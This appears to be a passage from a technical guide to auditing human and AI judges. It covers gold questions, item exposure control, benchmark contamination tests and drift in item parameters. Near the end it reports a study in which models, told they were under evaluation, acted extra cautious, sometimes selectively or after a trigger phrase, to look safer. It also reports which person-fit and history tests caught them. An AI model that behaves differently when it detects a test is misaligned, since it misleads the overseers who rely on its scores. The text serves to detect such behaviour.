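Ipeirotis (2011) objects to thresholds even when the measurement is accurate, because good workers have no reason to exceed the minimum and customers lose less skilled workers who are still useful. Ipeirotis proposes paying full price to workers who meet the required quality and paying others less, based on how many of them it would take to match that quality together.

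For example, if three workers are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Each would therefore earn about a third as much as one worker with 90% accuracy. Matching that worker would take 17 workers with 65% accuracy, so each of them would earn about a seventeenth as much. The complaint is strongest for honest workers who are near the threshold or fail by chance. Paying by measured quality would also need more gold questions than a pass mark does, because every difference in score would affect somebody's pay.

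#### Gold questions with feedback

Many platforms tell workers the right answer after each gold question. In one CrowdFlower job described in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), workers taking the entry quiz saw the correct answer and an explanation after they responded.

Hettiachchi and colleagues tested whether such feedback improves the work. They paid people to draw boxes around faces in photographs, and scored each photograph by how much the boxes overlapped with the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero. In the main version, about one photograph in five was a gold question. Workers learned that a photograph was a gold question only after finishing it, when they saw their boxes beside the correct ones.

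| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No gold questions | 73.7 |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible gold throughout | 75.5 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

Gold questions at the start raised average quality as much as gold questions throughout, but quality then declined as people continued, just as it did without gold questions. With regular gold questions, it held steady. Promising a bonus for good results worked no better than warning people about poor ones. Without gold questions, changing the pay or how the work was divided did not improve on the baseline.

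The improved version tested people more often at the start, showed them their current accuracy, gave them another gold question after a failure, and combined bonuses with blocking. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell from the experiment which ones helped. Many workers also left the visible-gold conditions after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this, but some of the improvement may come from weaker workers leaving rather than from workers learning. The statistical tests compared individual annotations, although the baseline had only 24 workers, so the small gain from 73.7 to 75.5 is less certain than it looks.

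Feedback changes the accuracy that an auditor is trying to measure. After ten corrections, a worker's early results no longer describe their current accuracy, and a question whose answer they have seen can't test them again. A customer who mainly wants better labels should probably give feedback, but an auditor who wants to estimate the accuracy of labels people have already produced should hide the answers.

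### Applying the records to AI judges

A fixed AI model that gives each verdict in a fresh conversation isn't affected by fatigue, earlier feedback or how rare wrong answers have become. It therefore has little need for calibration tests before every shift, and the gains from visible gold aren't evidence of how it would respond. The prevalence effect shouldn't arise either, so correcting verdicts with error rates from a set containing a different share of wrong answers is safer for an AI judge than for a human one. These differences narrow if the AI judge marks many items in one conversation or keeps notes between them.

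Fatigue may affect human judges' results less than employers assume. The EU limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, but screeners in one of Buser's laboratory studies maintained their detection performance for an hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study, hit rates fell with time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports that crowd workers were also consistent over long periods. The study mostly measured their accuracy against other workers' majority votes, which matched the researchers' own checks 98.2% of the time in a sample of 1,000 answers.

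The screeners' figure of about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7 depends on how much the screeners at one airport differed from one another, so an auditor of AI judges shouldn't copy it. To decide whether a single AI judge is accurate enough, an auditor should use the standard error instead.

Covert tests are also worth imitating. An auditor could use planted errors that take little work to make every week, occasionally add natural errors confirmed by experts, and check whether the judges that catch more planted errors also catch more natural ones. With only a few judges, the comparison would be rough, but it could still show that the planted errors are much too easy to catch.

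Testing organisations already apply some of the same standards to people and machines. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) covers both human raters and automated scoring at ETS. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) add practices for collecting evidence that scores from generative AI are valid, so a good record with human raters or older scoring software, which relied on features chosen by hand, is not enough to justify using it.

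A developer can also give an AI judge something like feedback by putting corrected examples into its prompt or training it on its mistakes. This produces a different judge, which the auditor has to measure again with items that were not among the corrections.

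## Exposure simulations and tests for leaked items

The items that measure a judge best are also the most likely to leak, because they get the most use. The problem is clearest in computerised adaptive testing, where software estimates the judge's ability from the answers so far, then gives the unused item that is most informative at that ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 has four times the peak information of an item with a discrimination of 1. The software therefore uses the few most discriminating items near each ability level repeatedly and rarely uses the rest.

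Exposure is highest at the start of the test. If every session opens with an ability estimate of 0, every judge gets the same first item, so its exposure rate is 100%. Only two items can come next, one for judges who answered correctly and one for judges who didn't, so at least one of them appears in half the sessions or more.

Auditors can spread exposure more evenly across items, but they can lower the average rate only by enlarging the pool or shortening the test. Every session of a 30-item test uses 30 items, so the exposure rates of all items in the pool must add up to 30. With 250 items in the pool, the average rate is 12% whatever the selection rule.

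Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe two problems with using items unevenly. Test takers may prepare for the overused items, which makes those items easier and inflates scores. The testing agency has also paid to develop items it rarely uses.

### Exposure and compromise

Exposure means only that somebody has used an item. In *Defining Item Compromise*, Zara (2006) counts an item as compromised if it performs differently than before, usually because it has become easier, and there is good reason to blame overuse or the spread of its content. An auditor can't tell from a count of uses whether an item has leaked, because a single test taker can compromise an item by publishing it, and an item may stay secure after hundreds of thousands of uses.

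Zara's definition doesn't cover items that an AI judge learned before the auditor first used them. The auditor has no earlier results to compare, so these items just look easy.

Zara also distinguishes a compromised item from a compromised test, in which leaks have inflated people's scores. Suppose 20% of the items have leaked and a judge gets all of those right. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% would score 92%, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would score 68%. Leaks therefore inflate scores most in sets of hard items, which auditors need to tell good judges apart.

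### The Sympson–Hetter method

Sympson and Hetter proposed the best-known way of capping exposure in 1985. Each item gets a number K between 0 and 1, the probability that the software will use the item once it has selected it. The auditor finds the values of K by simulation:

1. Choose a maximum exposure rate, r, and set K to 1 for every item.
2. Simulate many tests with a typical mix of abilities, and record the share of sessions in which the software selects each item.
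3. If that share is above r, set K to r divided by the share. Otherwise set K to 1.
4. Repeat the simulation with the new values until the exposure rates settle at or below r.

In a real session, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 whenever it selects an item. If the number is at most K, the judge gets the item. Otherwise, the software sets the item aside for the rest of the session and tries the next most informative one.

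Suppose r is 20% and each round simulates 1,000 sessions:

| Item | Selections in round 1 | New K | Selections in round 2 | New K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.40 | 500 | 0.40 |
| B | 150 | 1 | 350 | 0.57 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 200 | 1 |

With K at 0.40, item A appears in 200 sessions instead of 500. The software replaces it with B in 200 of the other 300 sessions and with C in 100, which pushes B over the limit. Lowering K for B will make C appear in more sessions, so one round of adjustments isn't enough.

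The simulations take a lot of time, and the auditor has to rerun them whenever the pool or the mix of judges changes. Revuelta and Ponsoda proposed a simpler rule in 1998 that needs no simulation. Under this rule, the software stops offering an item once its exposure rate reaches the limit.

If the simulation covers a wide range of abilities, an item could also stay under a 20% cap on overall exposure and still go to nearly every judge at one ability level. An auditor who compares a dozen leading AI models may have only judges at that level. Later versions of the method address this by giving each item a separate K for each level. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (Stocking, 1993) extends the method to account for items that share material, such as several questions about one passage.

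### Stratifying by discrimination

Chang and Ying suggested in 1999 that the software should save its most discriminating items for the end of the test. Early on, the ability estimate is too rough to make good use of them. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea (2006), in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, set out the procedure, and used these numbers in their simulations:

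1. Sort 250 items by discrimination and divide them into five strata of 50.
2. Take the first six items of the test from the least discriminating stratum, the next six from the stratum above it, and so on up to the most discriminating.
3. Within a stratum, always choose the unused item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

Every stratum then has the same average exposure rate of 12%, so the discriminating items no longer get most of the use. But stratification does not limit how often a single item within a stratum is used, so some researchers combine it with the Sympson–Hetter method.

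Discriminating items are often harder, so stratifying by discrimination can leave a stratum without easy or hard items. Blocking remedies this. The auditor sorts the items by difficulty into 50 blocks of five, then puts the least discriminating item of each block into the lowest stratum, the next into the second stratum, and so on.

Barrada and colleagues simulated 5,000 test takers for each of 20 item pools. They reported how unevenly each method used the items, which can be converted into overlap, the average share of items that two test takers have in common. Overlap would be 12% if every item were used equally often.

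| Pool | Blocking | Error in ability estimates | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination unrelated to difficulty | No | 0.289 | 15.5% |
| Discrimination unrelated to difficulty | Yes | 0.290 | 13.9% |
| Harder items discriminate more | No | 0.302 | 19.2% |
| Harder items discriminate more | Yes | 0.291 | 13.9% |

Blocking brought the overlap close to its minimum with almost no loss of precision, and precision improved where harder items discriminated more. Errors fell by about another 5% when the procedure also accounted for guessing. To do this, it sorted items by maximum information and matched each judge to the point where an item is most informative. That adjustment should matter more for yes/no items.

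### What exposure control costs in precision

Barrada and colleagues did not simulate a test without stratification, so their errors don't show what stratification itself costs. Most of the comparisons that Georgiadou and colleagues review do include other methods, but the review gives their results in words:

- In a 2002 simulation with partial-credit scoring, stratification reduced precision only minimally compared with no exposure control. The Sympson–Hetter method controlled exposure more tightly, at a greater cost in precision.
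- In a 1998 comparison of five methods, a version with separate limits for each ability level kept closest to its targets and had the lowest overlap. It lost some precision, mainly for the weakest and strongest test takers.
- In a 2003 comparison, stratification, Sympson–Hetter and a method that favours rarely used items had similar reliability and error. Only the last of these used every item.

Not all studies favour stratification. Davis found that it did poorly with two models for partial-credit scoring, and that picking at random among the six most informative items worked better. Picking among three did not control exposure well enough. Random choice is also by far the easiest method to set up.

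As a rough example, suppose an unrestricted test uses 30 items with a discrimination of 1.5, all matched in difficulty to the judge's ability, and exposure control lowers the average discrimination to 1.2. The standard error of the ability estimate would rise from 0.24 to 0.30, and the test would need 47 items to bring it back to 0.24. The 17 extra items would add little work for an AI judge, but with 250 items in the pool they would raise the average exposure rate from 12% to 19% and undo part of the benefit of exposure control.

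### Exposure in adaptive tests of AI models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, report exposure figures for ATLAS, a system that gives AI models adaptive versions of public benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters from the answers of more than 3,000 models. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative items and stops when the standard error reaches a target, after at least 30 items. These are the results with the strictest target, a standard error of 0.1:

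| Benchmark | Items in pool | Items per model | Overlap | Reported average exposure | Average over the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 11.3% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 17.3% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 18.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| ARC | 842 | 89 | 19.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 21.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% |

The last column is the number of items per model divided by the size of the pool. The reported averages are higher, probably because they leave out items that no model received. If so, only about 1,060 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items were ever used.

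Li and colleagues take the low averages as a sign that ATLAS doesn't rely on a small subset of items. The overlap is less reassuring. It also equals the average exposure rate of the items a model is given, so a typical item in a GSM8K session went to about a fifth of the models. On HellaSwag, the overlap is 15 times what it would be if ATLAS used the whole pool evenly.

Results are much worse for small pools. Li and colleagues also tested single subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of examination questions. With the strictest target, every model received all 77 college chemistry items, so exposure and overlap were both 100%. With a target of 0.3, models needed only 18 items on average and overlap fell to 42%, but the average error in estimated ability rose from 0.029 to 0.116. They measured error against the estimate from the whole pool, so a test that used the whole pool was bound to have a low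 error. An auditor with 300 private items is closer to the chemistry case than to HellaSwag.

### What changes when the judge is an AI model

An auditor who sends an item to a company's hosted AI model gives the company the exact text, whereas human test takers can pass on only what they remember. Anyone at the company with access to the stored requests may be able to read the item, and if it ends up in training data, every copy of the next model may have learned it. Capping an item's exposure at 20% of sessions therefore gives little protection if those sessions include one with each company.

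Counting the companies that have received an item therefore makes more sense than counting the sessions that have used it. An auditor with 500 items and judges from five companies could share 80 items among all the judges and reserve 84 more for each company. A leak at one company would then affect at most 164 items. But judges from different companies could be compared directly only on the 80 shared items. For two judges with about 90% accuracy, that raises the standard error of the difference from 1.9 to 4.7 percentage points.

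Zara mentions a national testing programme that was gathering evidence of candidates treating their first attempt as a chance to study, and recommends withholding items that a candidate has already seen. An AI judge can't learn from a first attempt in this way if the model is fixed and starts each conversation afresh. The main danger with AI is that the next version of the model may have been trained on the item. An auditor should record when each company first received each item, and treat the item as exposed for any model that the company trains after that date.

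Models with downloadable weights pose less risk of leaks because an auditor can run them on local computers without sending the items to anyone else. This makes them useful for trying out new items, although an item that is hard for those models may be easy for the judge under audit.

Judges may notice a test item even if it has been kept secret. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) showed that colluding crowd workers can identify gold questions. AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

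### Defences and the leaks they leave open

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the defence that each one gets past. The examples here apply their five types to audits of judges:

| Type of leak | What reaches the judge | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Last year's audit items are in the training data | Keep the items private |
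| Derivative | The material behind the item | The judge has read the original of a paper in which the auditor planted an error | Control where the material comes from |
| Temporal | The outcome | The judge has read the results of an experiment that it must predict | Use outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern | The judge has learned to spot one common kind of planted error | Change the items and report how the score changes |
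| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The key is in a file that the judge can open | Remove the answers, cut network access and read the transcripts |

Keeping items private stops only direct leaks. A judge that can search the web may still find an answer published after its training ended, so the auditor has to check each run for answers found this way, even with carefully made items.

Angulo and colleagues use their classification to argue which defence should stop which leak, but they did not test the defences. To check what people disclose, they had two outside coders read system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and 38 documents entered the final count. Only 5% fully described their controls on direct leaks, and none addressed all five types of leak. The coders often disagreed, particularly about when acquired answers were possible, so these rates are rough. Still,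 an auditor can't expect a published score to come with enough detail to rule out leaks.

#### Fresh variants

Rewriting an item may help against both direct and distributional leaks. Angulo and colleagues cite research in which models that did well on new word problems often failed on versions with different names or numbers, or with an irrelevant clause added. A judge that has only memorised an item or its pattern should also struggle with a rewritten version.

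The new version may have a wrong key. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to look for flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks and their revised versions. The judges found 45% of sampled MMLU items on the web, compared with 24% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version with extra wrong options written by AI models. But the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. For example, one MMLU-Pro item asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but an AI model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

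AI models also did badly when Balepur and colleagues asked them to repair the wording of TruthfulQA items. Depending on the model, between 56% and 68% of the repaired items had a new writing error. An auditor should therefore check every variant's key as carefully as a new item's. Variants are safest when a program can recompute the answer, as it can when the numbers in an arithmetic problem change.

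Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the items, so that others can make new ones. This prevents a fixed set of items from going stale, but it also gives a developer an unlimited supply of practice items. An auditor who wants to catch learned patterns should probably keep at least part of the procedure private.

#### Single use

Using each item only once is the most dependable protection against leaks through the audit itself, because an item that leaks afterwards won't be used again. Four audits a year with 300 items each would need 1,200 keys, or 200 hours of expert time at ten minutes per key. The auditor would also lose anchor items, which make it easy to compare one quarter with the next. A reasonable compromise is to discard most items after one use and keep a small, closely guarded set of anchors.

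#### Marker strings and contracts

A marker string is a unique piece of text that an auditor adds to any file containing test items. Developers can search their training data for the string and leave out the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, that is strong evidence that a marked file was in its training data. The method fails if somebody copies the items without the string, or if a developer doesn't filter out files that contain it. It also does little to protect items that the auditor has sent to a company in requests without the marker.

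A contract can cover those requests by forbidding the company to keep them or train on them. But it is hard to enforce, because an auditor can't inspect the company's storage or its training data. Angulo and colleagues describe a similar limit of their disclosure form, which makes a missing statement obvious but can't prevent a false one. A contract is still worth having, since it costs little and most of the risk may come from routine data collection rather than deliberate cheating. But an auditor shouldn't treat it as a reason to reuse items indefinitely.

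### Tests for leakage

The simplest test is to search the web for the item. Balepur and colleagues gave each question and its answer to a search service, then had an AI model decide whether the results contained the item. They compared the model's verdicts with those of people who had searched for 229 items on four search engines. When the test used Google's service and GPT-5, 86% of the items it flagged were online, and 71% of all its verdicts were correct.

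These figures imply that the test found only about 56% of the items that people had found, partly because Google's search API returns fewer results than its public search page. The rate may differ on ordinary benchmarks, because the sample deliberately included many items that an earlier run had flagged. Web search can't detect private leaks, so it can't show whether a company has trained on items from its stored requests.

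An auditor with access to the training data can search it directly, but searching for matching text misses reworded items. In 2023 research cited by Angulo and colleagues, a fairly small model trained on reworded test items reached the level of GPT-4, and text-matching filters did not catch the reworded items. Balepur and colleagues found that searching public training collections for the exact question was significantly less accurate than their web search.

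Auditors can also test for leaks by questioning the model, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A model that recites an unpublished item word for word has almost certainly seen it, but one that can't may still have learned the answer.

Statistical detectors look for subtler traces in a model's responses. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten of them by leaking half of each benchmark's questions to a model during training and checking whether the detectors can tell the two halves apart. According to the paper, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, conceals the contamination. Since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, a clean result from these detectors is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

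An auditor can compare the judge's scores on old and fresh items instead of looking for traces of a leak. This works even if the leak was private and the company discloses nothing, but it takes many items. If a judge gets 90% of old items right and 84% of fresh ones, the gap is statistically significant only with about 240 items of each kind. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the auditor needs nearly 500 of each. The old and fresh items must also be equally hard. Even then, the comparison can miss a leak if the judge has learned the general pattern, because it will do well on both sets.

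The result of a leak test can soon go out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, warns that the next web crawl may contaminate a benchmark that is clean today. It recommends recording what kind of leak the test looked for, what access it needed, how often it raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the release of the items and the end of the model's training.

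### How a leak changes difficulty and discrimination

A leak should make an item look easier, but its effect on discrimination depends on which judges know the key. Suppose a share m of judges have memorised it, regardless of ability. If P is the chance of a correct answer without the leak, the new chance is

m + (1 − m)P

This is the same as adding a guessing floor of m. If the analyst fits a two-parameter model, which has no floor, the curve becomes flatter and shifts towards lower ability. The table shows this for an item with a difficulty and discrimination of 1. The last two columns describe the two-parameter curve that passes through both percentages.

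| Who knows the key | Correct at ability 0 | Correct at ability 2 | Apparent difficulty | Apparent discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27% | 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% of judges at both levels | 49% | 81% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 60% at ability 2, nobody at ability 0 | 27% | 89% | 0.64 | 1.56 |

Balepur and colleagues found the pattern in the second row. On average, the items their test found online were easier and had lower discrimination than the others. They estimated these values from the answers of only ten AI models, which is too few to trust the estimates for any single item.

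Accuracy was higher on the items found online in only four of the 12 benchmarks. Average accuracy across the benchmarks was 78% on items found online and 76% on the rest, compared with 85% and 75% on MMLU. Many of the online copies were on flashcard and tutoring sites, where standard questions that were already easy may be more common. Balepur and colleagues compared different items, not the same items before and after a leak, so they couldn't tell whether the leak or easier questions explained the higher accuracy.

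The third row of the table is the more troublesome case for an auditor. If the strongest models are the ones that have memorised the key, the leaked item looks more discriminating than it is. A rule that picks the most informative items will then use the leaked item more often, and a screen that removes items with low discrimination will keep it.

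## Repeated measurement and drift in item parameters

Suppose a judge gets 80% of the anchor items right in March and 88% in September. The judge may have improved, but some of the anchors may also have leaked, or the scoring software may now accept answers it used to reject. Some keys may also have gone out of date, so the judge gains marks for repeating answers that used to be right.

Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination that isn't due to a change in the judges' ability. It can happen even if the item hasn't leaked. *How much item drift is too much?* (O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an examination question about HIV, which would have tested an obscure topic in immunology in 1986 but current events by 1992.

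### Why answers alone can't identify the cause

The Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so the answers look the same whether every judge improves by 0.5 or every item becomes 0.5 easier.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show how this can mislead an analyst who trusts the wrong anchor. In their example, three of five items stay the same and two become easier. The table restates it for judges whose ability hasn't changed:

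| | True change | Apparent change if the analyst holds item 5 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Difficulty of item 4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Difficulty of item 5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Average ability of the judges | 0 | +0.8 |

Both columns predict exactly the same answers, so collecting more answers won't help. The data show that items 1 and 5 have moved 0.8 apart, but not which of them moved.

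The analyst has to bring in an outside assumption, commonly that most items haven't changed. The analyst then picks the shift in ability that minimizes the sum of the absolute changes in difficulty, which amounts to treating the median change as zero. This gives the right answer here because three of the five items are stable, but it could have given the wrong one if three had drifted.

### Displacement and the robust z statistic

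Displacement is the difference between the difficulty at which an analyst has fixed an anchor and the difficulty that the new answers alone would give it. Analysts measure it in logits, the units of the ability and difficulty scale. To decide whether an anchor has moved unusually far, many of them use the robust z statistic, which Huynh and Meyer (2010), in *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items*, extended from the Rasch model to more complex ones:

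robust z = (change in difficulty − median change) / (0.74 × interquartile range of the changes)

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the changes. Multiplying it by 0.74 makes it match the standard deviation when the changes follow a bell curve. Analysts usually flag an item if its robust z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Here are eight anchors, one of which has become much easier:

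| Anchor | Change in difficulty | Ordinary z | Robust z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 8 | −1.20 | −2.4 | −10.8 |

The first seven changes average +0.01, but including anchor 8 moves the average to −0.14. With mean linking, the judges would appear to have improved by 0.14, enough to raise accuracy from 80% to 82%.

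The ordinary z only just flags anchor 8, because the anchor's own value inflates the standard deviation used to calculate z. With eight items, an ordinary z can never exceed 2.47, however far one item moves. A single extreme value has little effect on the median and the interquartile range.

The numbers in this example are much tidier than most auditors can expect. About 650 judges would have to answer well-matched items each time for random error alone to be as small as the scatter among the first seven anchors. With 12 judges, the standard error of each change would be about 0.8, so a true change of 1.2 would not stand out. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports a similar problem in a set of students' answers where a typical item had about five responses per period. An item's success rate would have had to rise from 50% to 92% between periods for the change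 to be detectable.

Displacement can also make stable items appear to drift. In *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, Stahl and Muckle (2007) explain that a widely used program centres its new estimates on zero, so the displacements must add up to zero. If some items become easier, the others appear to become harder. In the table above, centring would make the seven stable anchors look about 0.15 harder on average. In simulations where all the drifting items became easier, the artefact was large enough to be mistaken for real drift only when half of the items drifted. Stahl and Muckle recommend plotting the displacements, because items that all appear to have moved by the same small amount have probably not moved.

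### Cut-offs for dropping anchors

Examiners disagree about how much drift to allow. Common cut-offs are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 logits. O'Neill and colleagues report that the American Board of Family Medicine typically flags 10% to 25% of its anchors with a cut-off of 0.6. The American Board of Pediatrics flags 5% to 15% on its largest examinations and 10% to 30% on examinations with far fewer candidates. Sampling error probably accounts for some of that difference, so an auditor with few judges should expect a fixed cut-off to flag many items that haven't drifted.

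A cut-off can also miss real drift. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) simulated safety prompts, some of which shifted in difficulty by 0.46, and flagged any with a statistically significant change of more than 0.5. This rule caught between 32% and 40% of the shifted prompts and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. It would catch a higher share of larger shifts, but an auditor who wants to detect shifts of half a logit should set the cut-off well below 0.5.

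The share of items that robust z flags is a poor measure of how much drift there is, because robust z divides each item's change in difficulty by the spread of all the changes. If the changes are normally distributed, it flags about 5% of items however large or small the changes are. *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (He, 2022) re-estimated the difficulty of about 9,700 items from an adaptive school test, at least four years after the original estimates. Robust z flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of the items, depending on the subject. The sizes of the changes are more informative. About 80% of the items had moved by no more than 0.3 logits, and the largest change was 1.35 logits.

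#### The cost of dropping too many

Dropping a suspicious anchor removes a possible bias but leaves fewer anchors to carry the link. Steedle (2022), in *Finding Stability*, measured the result with real answers to the ACT, an American college admissions test. The same test form had gone to two groups of students two years apart, so a perfect link would turn every score into itself. Steedle drew a quarter of the items at random as anchors, applied five ways of screening them, linked the two sets of results and repeated the process 100 times. These are averages over the four sections of the test:

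| Screening method | Anchors dropped | Error in linked scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Limits based on the test's own past changes | 2% | 0.26 |
| Delta method | 3% | 0.27 |
| Squared distance between the item's two curves | 7% | 0.29 |
| Robust z | 15% | 0.31 |
| Significance test of the parameters | 37% | 0.35 |

The methods that dropped the most anchors gave the largest errors, mainly because their results varied more from one draw to the next. The significance test did worst because, with over 2,000 students, it flagged changes too small to matter. The differences are modest. Steedle compared the screens only with one another, not with keeping every anchor, so the study can't show that screening helps.

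The delta method is probably the most practical for an auditor, because it needs no item response model and no record of past changes. The analyst converts each item's percentage correct on the two occasions to a normal scale, plots one occasion against the other, draws a line through the points and flags items that lie unusually far from it.

Dropping anchors can also change what the anchor set measures. Researchers at ETS note that if a test has only a few items of one type, removing those that drifted can leave anchors that no longer resemble the test. If an auditor's anchors include six invented citations and four are dropped for drift, the link will depend almost entirely on items with other kinds of error.

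Rahmawati and Mardapi (2015), in *Modified Robust Z Method for Equating and Detecting Item Parameter Drift*, suggest a more useful criterion for dropping suspicious anchors. They link the tests with and without them and drop them only if expected scores differ by more than half a point, because smaller differences did not change who passed. An auditor could likewise check whether dropping the anchors changes the decision that depends on the audit. If the judge passes either way, the auditor can keep the anchors in the link and investigate them without urgency.

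Their simulations also show that robust z fails when too many anchors drift in the same direction. When a quarter of the anchors did, the method caught at least 97% of the drifting anchors. When 40% did, it caught between 10% and 39%, depending on the length of the anchor block. It still caught at least 95% when 40% drifted but some became easier and others harder.

The robust z can miss drift when many anchors drift together. Suppose four of ten anchors become 0.8 easier and six don't change. The median change is still zero, but the interquartile range is now 0.8, so the drifted anchors have a robust z of −0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8) = −1.35, which is too small to flag. If eight become 0.8 easier, the median change is −0.8, and the two stable anchors stand out instead. A leak could easily affect this many anchors, because anyone who copies one item from a file can copy the rest.

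### Testing whether an AI model still behaves as it did

A judge can also change while the items stay the same. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests three ways of detecting this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. The items included harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that test truthfulness. A safe or truthful response counted as correct. After removing items that couldn't distinguish between the AI models, they fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark.

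Their calibration shows how stable items can seem to drift. They divided the AI models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. On the benchmark AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half, because many had been picked for estimates that were too high by chance. The figure rose to 68% when the fitting procedure assumed in advance that extreme values are unlikely. An auditor who picks anchors for their high discrimination should therefore expect the estimates to fall at the next calibration.

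The eight benchmarks measured at least two abilities and probably three: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones. If a model becomes more cautious, its score rises on the harmful requests and falls on the harmless ones, and an average of both may hide the change.

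#### Checking the pattern of answers

The first of the three tests checks whether a model's right and wrong answers are consistent with the items' difficulty. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary. The person-fit statistic l_z is the difference between the log-likelihood of the model's answers and the log-likelihood expected for a model of that ability, divided by the standard deviation of the log-likelihood.

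Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of two easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of two hard ones. Its l_z is 0.7 if it passes the easy items and fails the hard ones, and −6.0 if it does the opposite, although it scores two out of four either way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged values of −0.87 or lower, a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

In one study, researchers created suspicious behaviour by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the models applied this caution to every item, only to the kind of harm they normally handled worst, or only after a trigger phrase. In each case a model could look safer than it normally was. With 196 items, the test caught 28 of 31 runs with caution on one kind of harm (90%) and 29 of 30 with a trigger phrase (97%), but only 11 of 31 with caution on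 every item (35%). A uniformly cautious model gives the same pattern of answers as an honest model that refuses more.

These rates come from few runs, so the 90% could plausibly be anything from 74% to 98%. The false alarms also matter more if cheating is rare. If five of 100 models behaved selectively, the test would flag about five selective models and nine or ten honest ones.

#### Comparing 40 items with the model's history

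An auditor with an earlier estimate of a model's ability can give the model 40 items and check whether the new estimate differs by more than the measurement error of such a short test. Uniform caution typically raised estimated ability by 1.69 logits, enough to raise a 50% chance of answering an average item correctly to 84%. The comparison detected 84% of those runs. Selective caution typically raised estimated ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, so this test is much less suited to detecting it.

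Together, the two tests caught between 94% and 97% of each type of run. Their combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10%, the rate for the first test alone. The comparison with history also assumes that the 40 items haven't changed. If they have leaked, the model's estimated ability will rise too, and the test will flag the rise without showing its cause.

#### Comparing individual answers

The most demanding test compares the model's answers, item by item, with answers the auditor saved from the same model, and can distinguish two models with the same overall ability. The 40-item test could not separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark, yet those pairs typically disagreed on about 1,050 items across the full set. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers to 500 items again from 16 hosted models, the comparison identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It did not separate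 two catalogue entries that appeared to be the same model.

An auditor first needs to know how often a model's results change when it answers the same items again. Results typically changed on 2.8% of items when a stable classifier scored the answers. The figure was 25% with a scorer that marked answers right or wrong by applying a fixed threshold to a similarity rating. One hosted model's answers differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when ordinary variation would have produced 2.0%. The model or the way the provider ran it had changed under the same name.

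All three tests detected models that followed an instruction to be cautious, but a model trained to evade the tests would probably be harder to catch. A match shows only that the provider's model behaves the same way on these items, not that it is the same model.

### Items in translation

An auditor who wants to compare judges in several languages might translate the anchors. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether translation changes item parameters. They gave about 100 AI models a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and questions from the benchmark MMLU in seven, then fitted item response models separately for each language.

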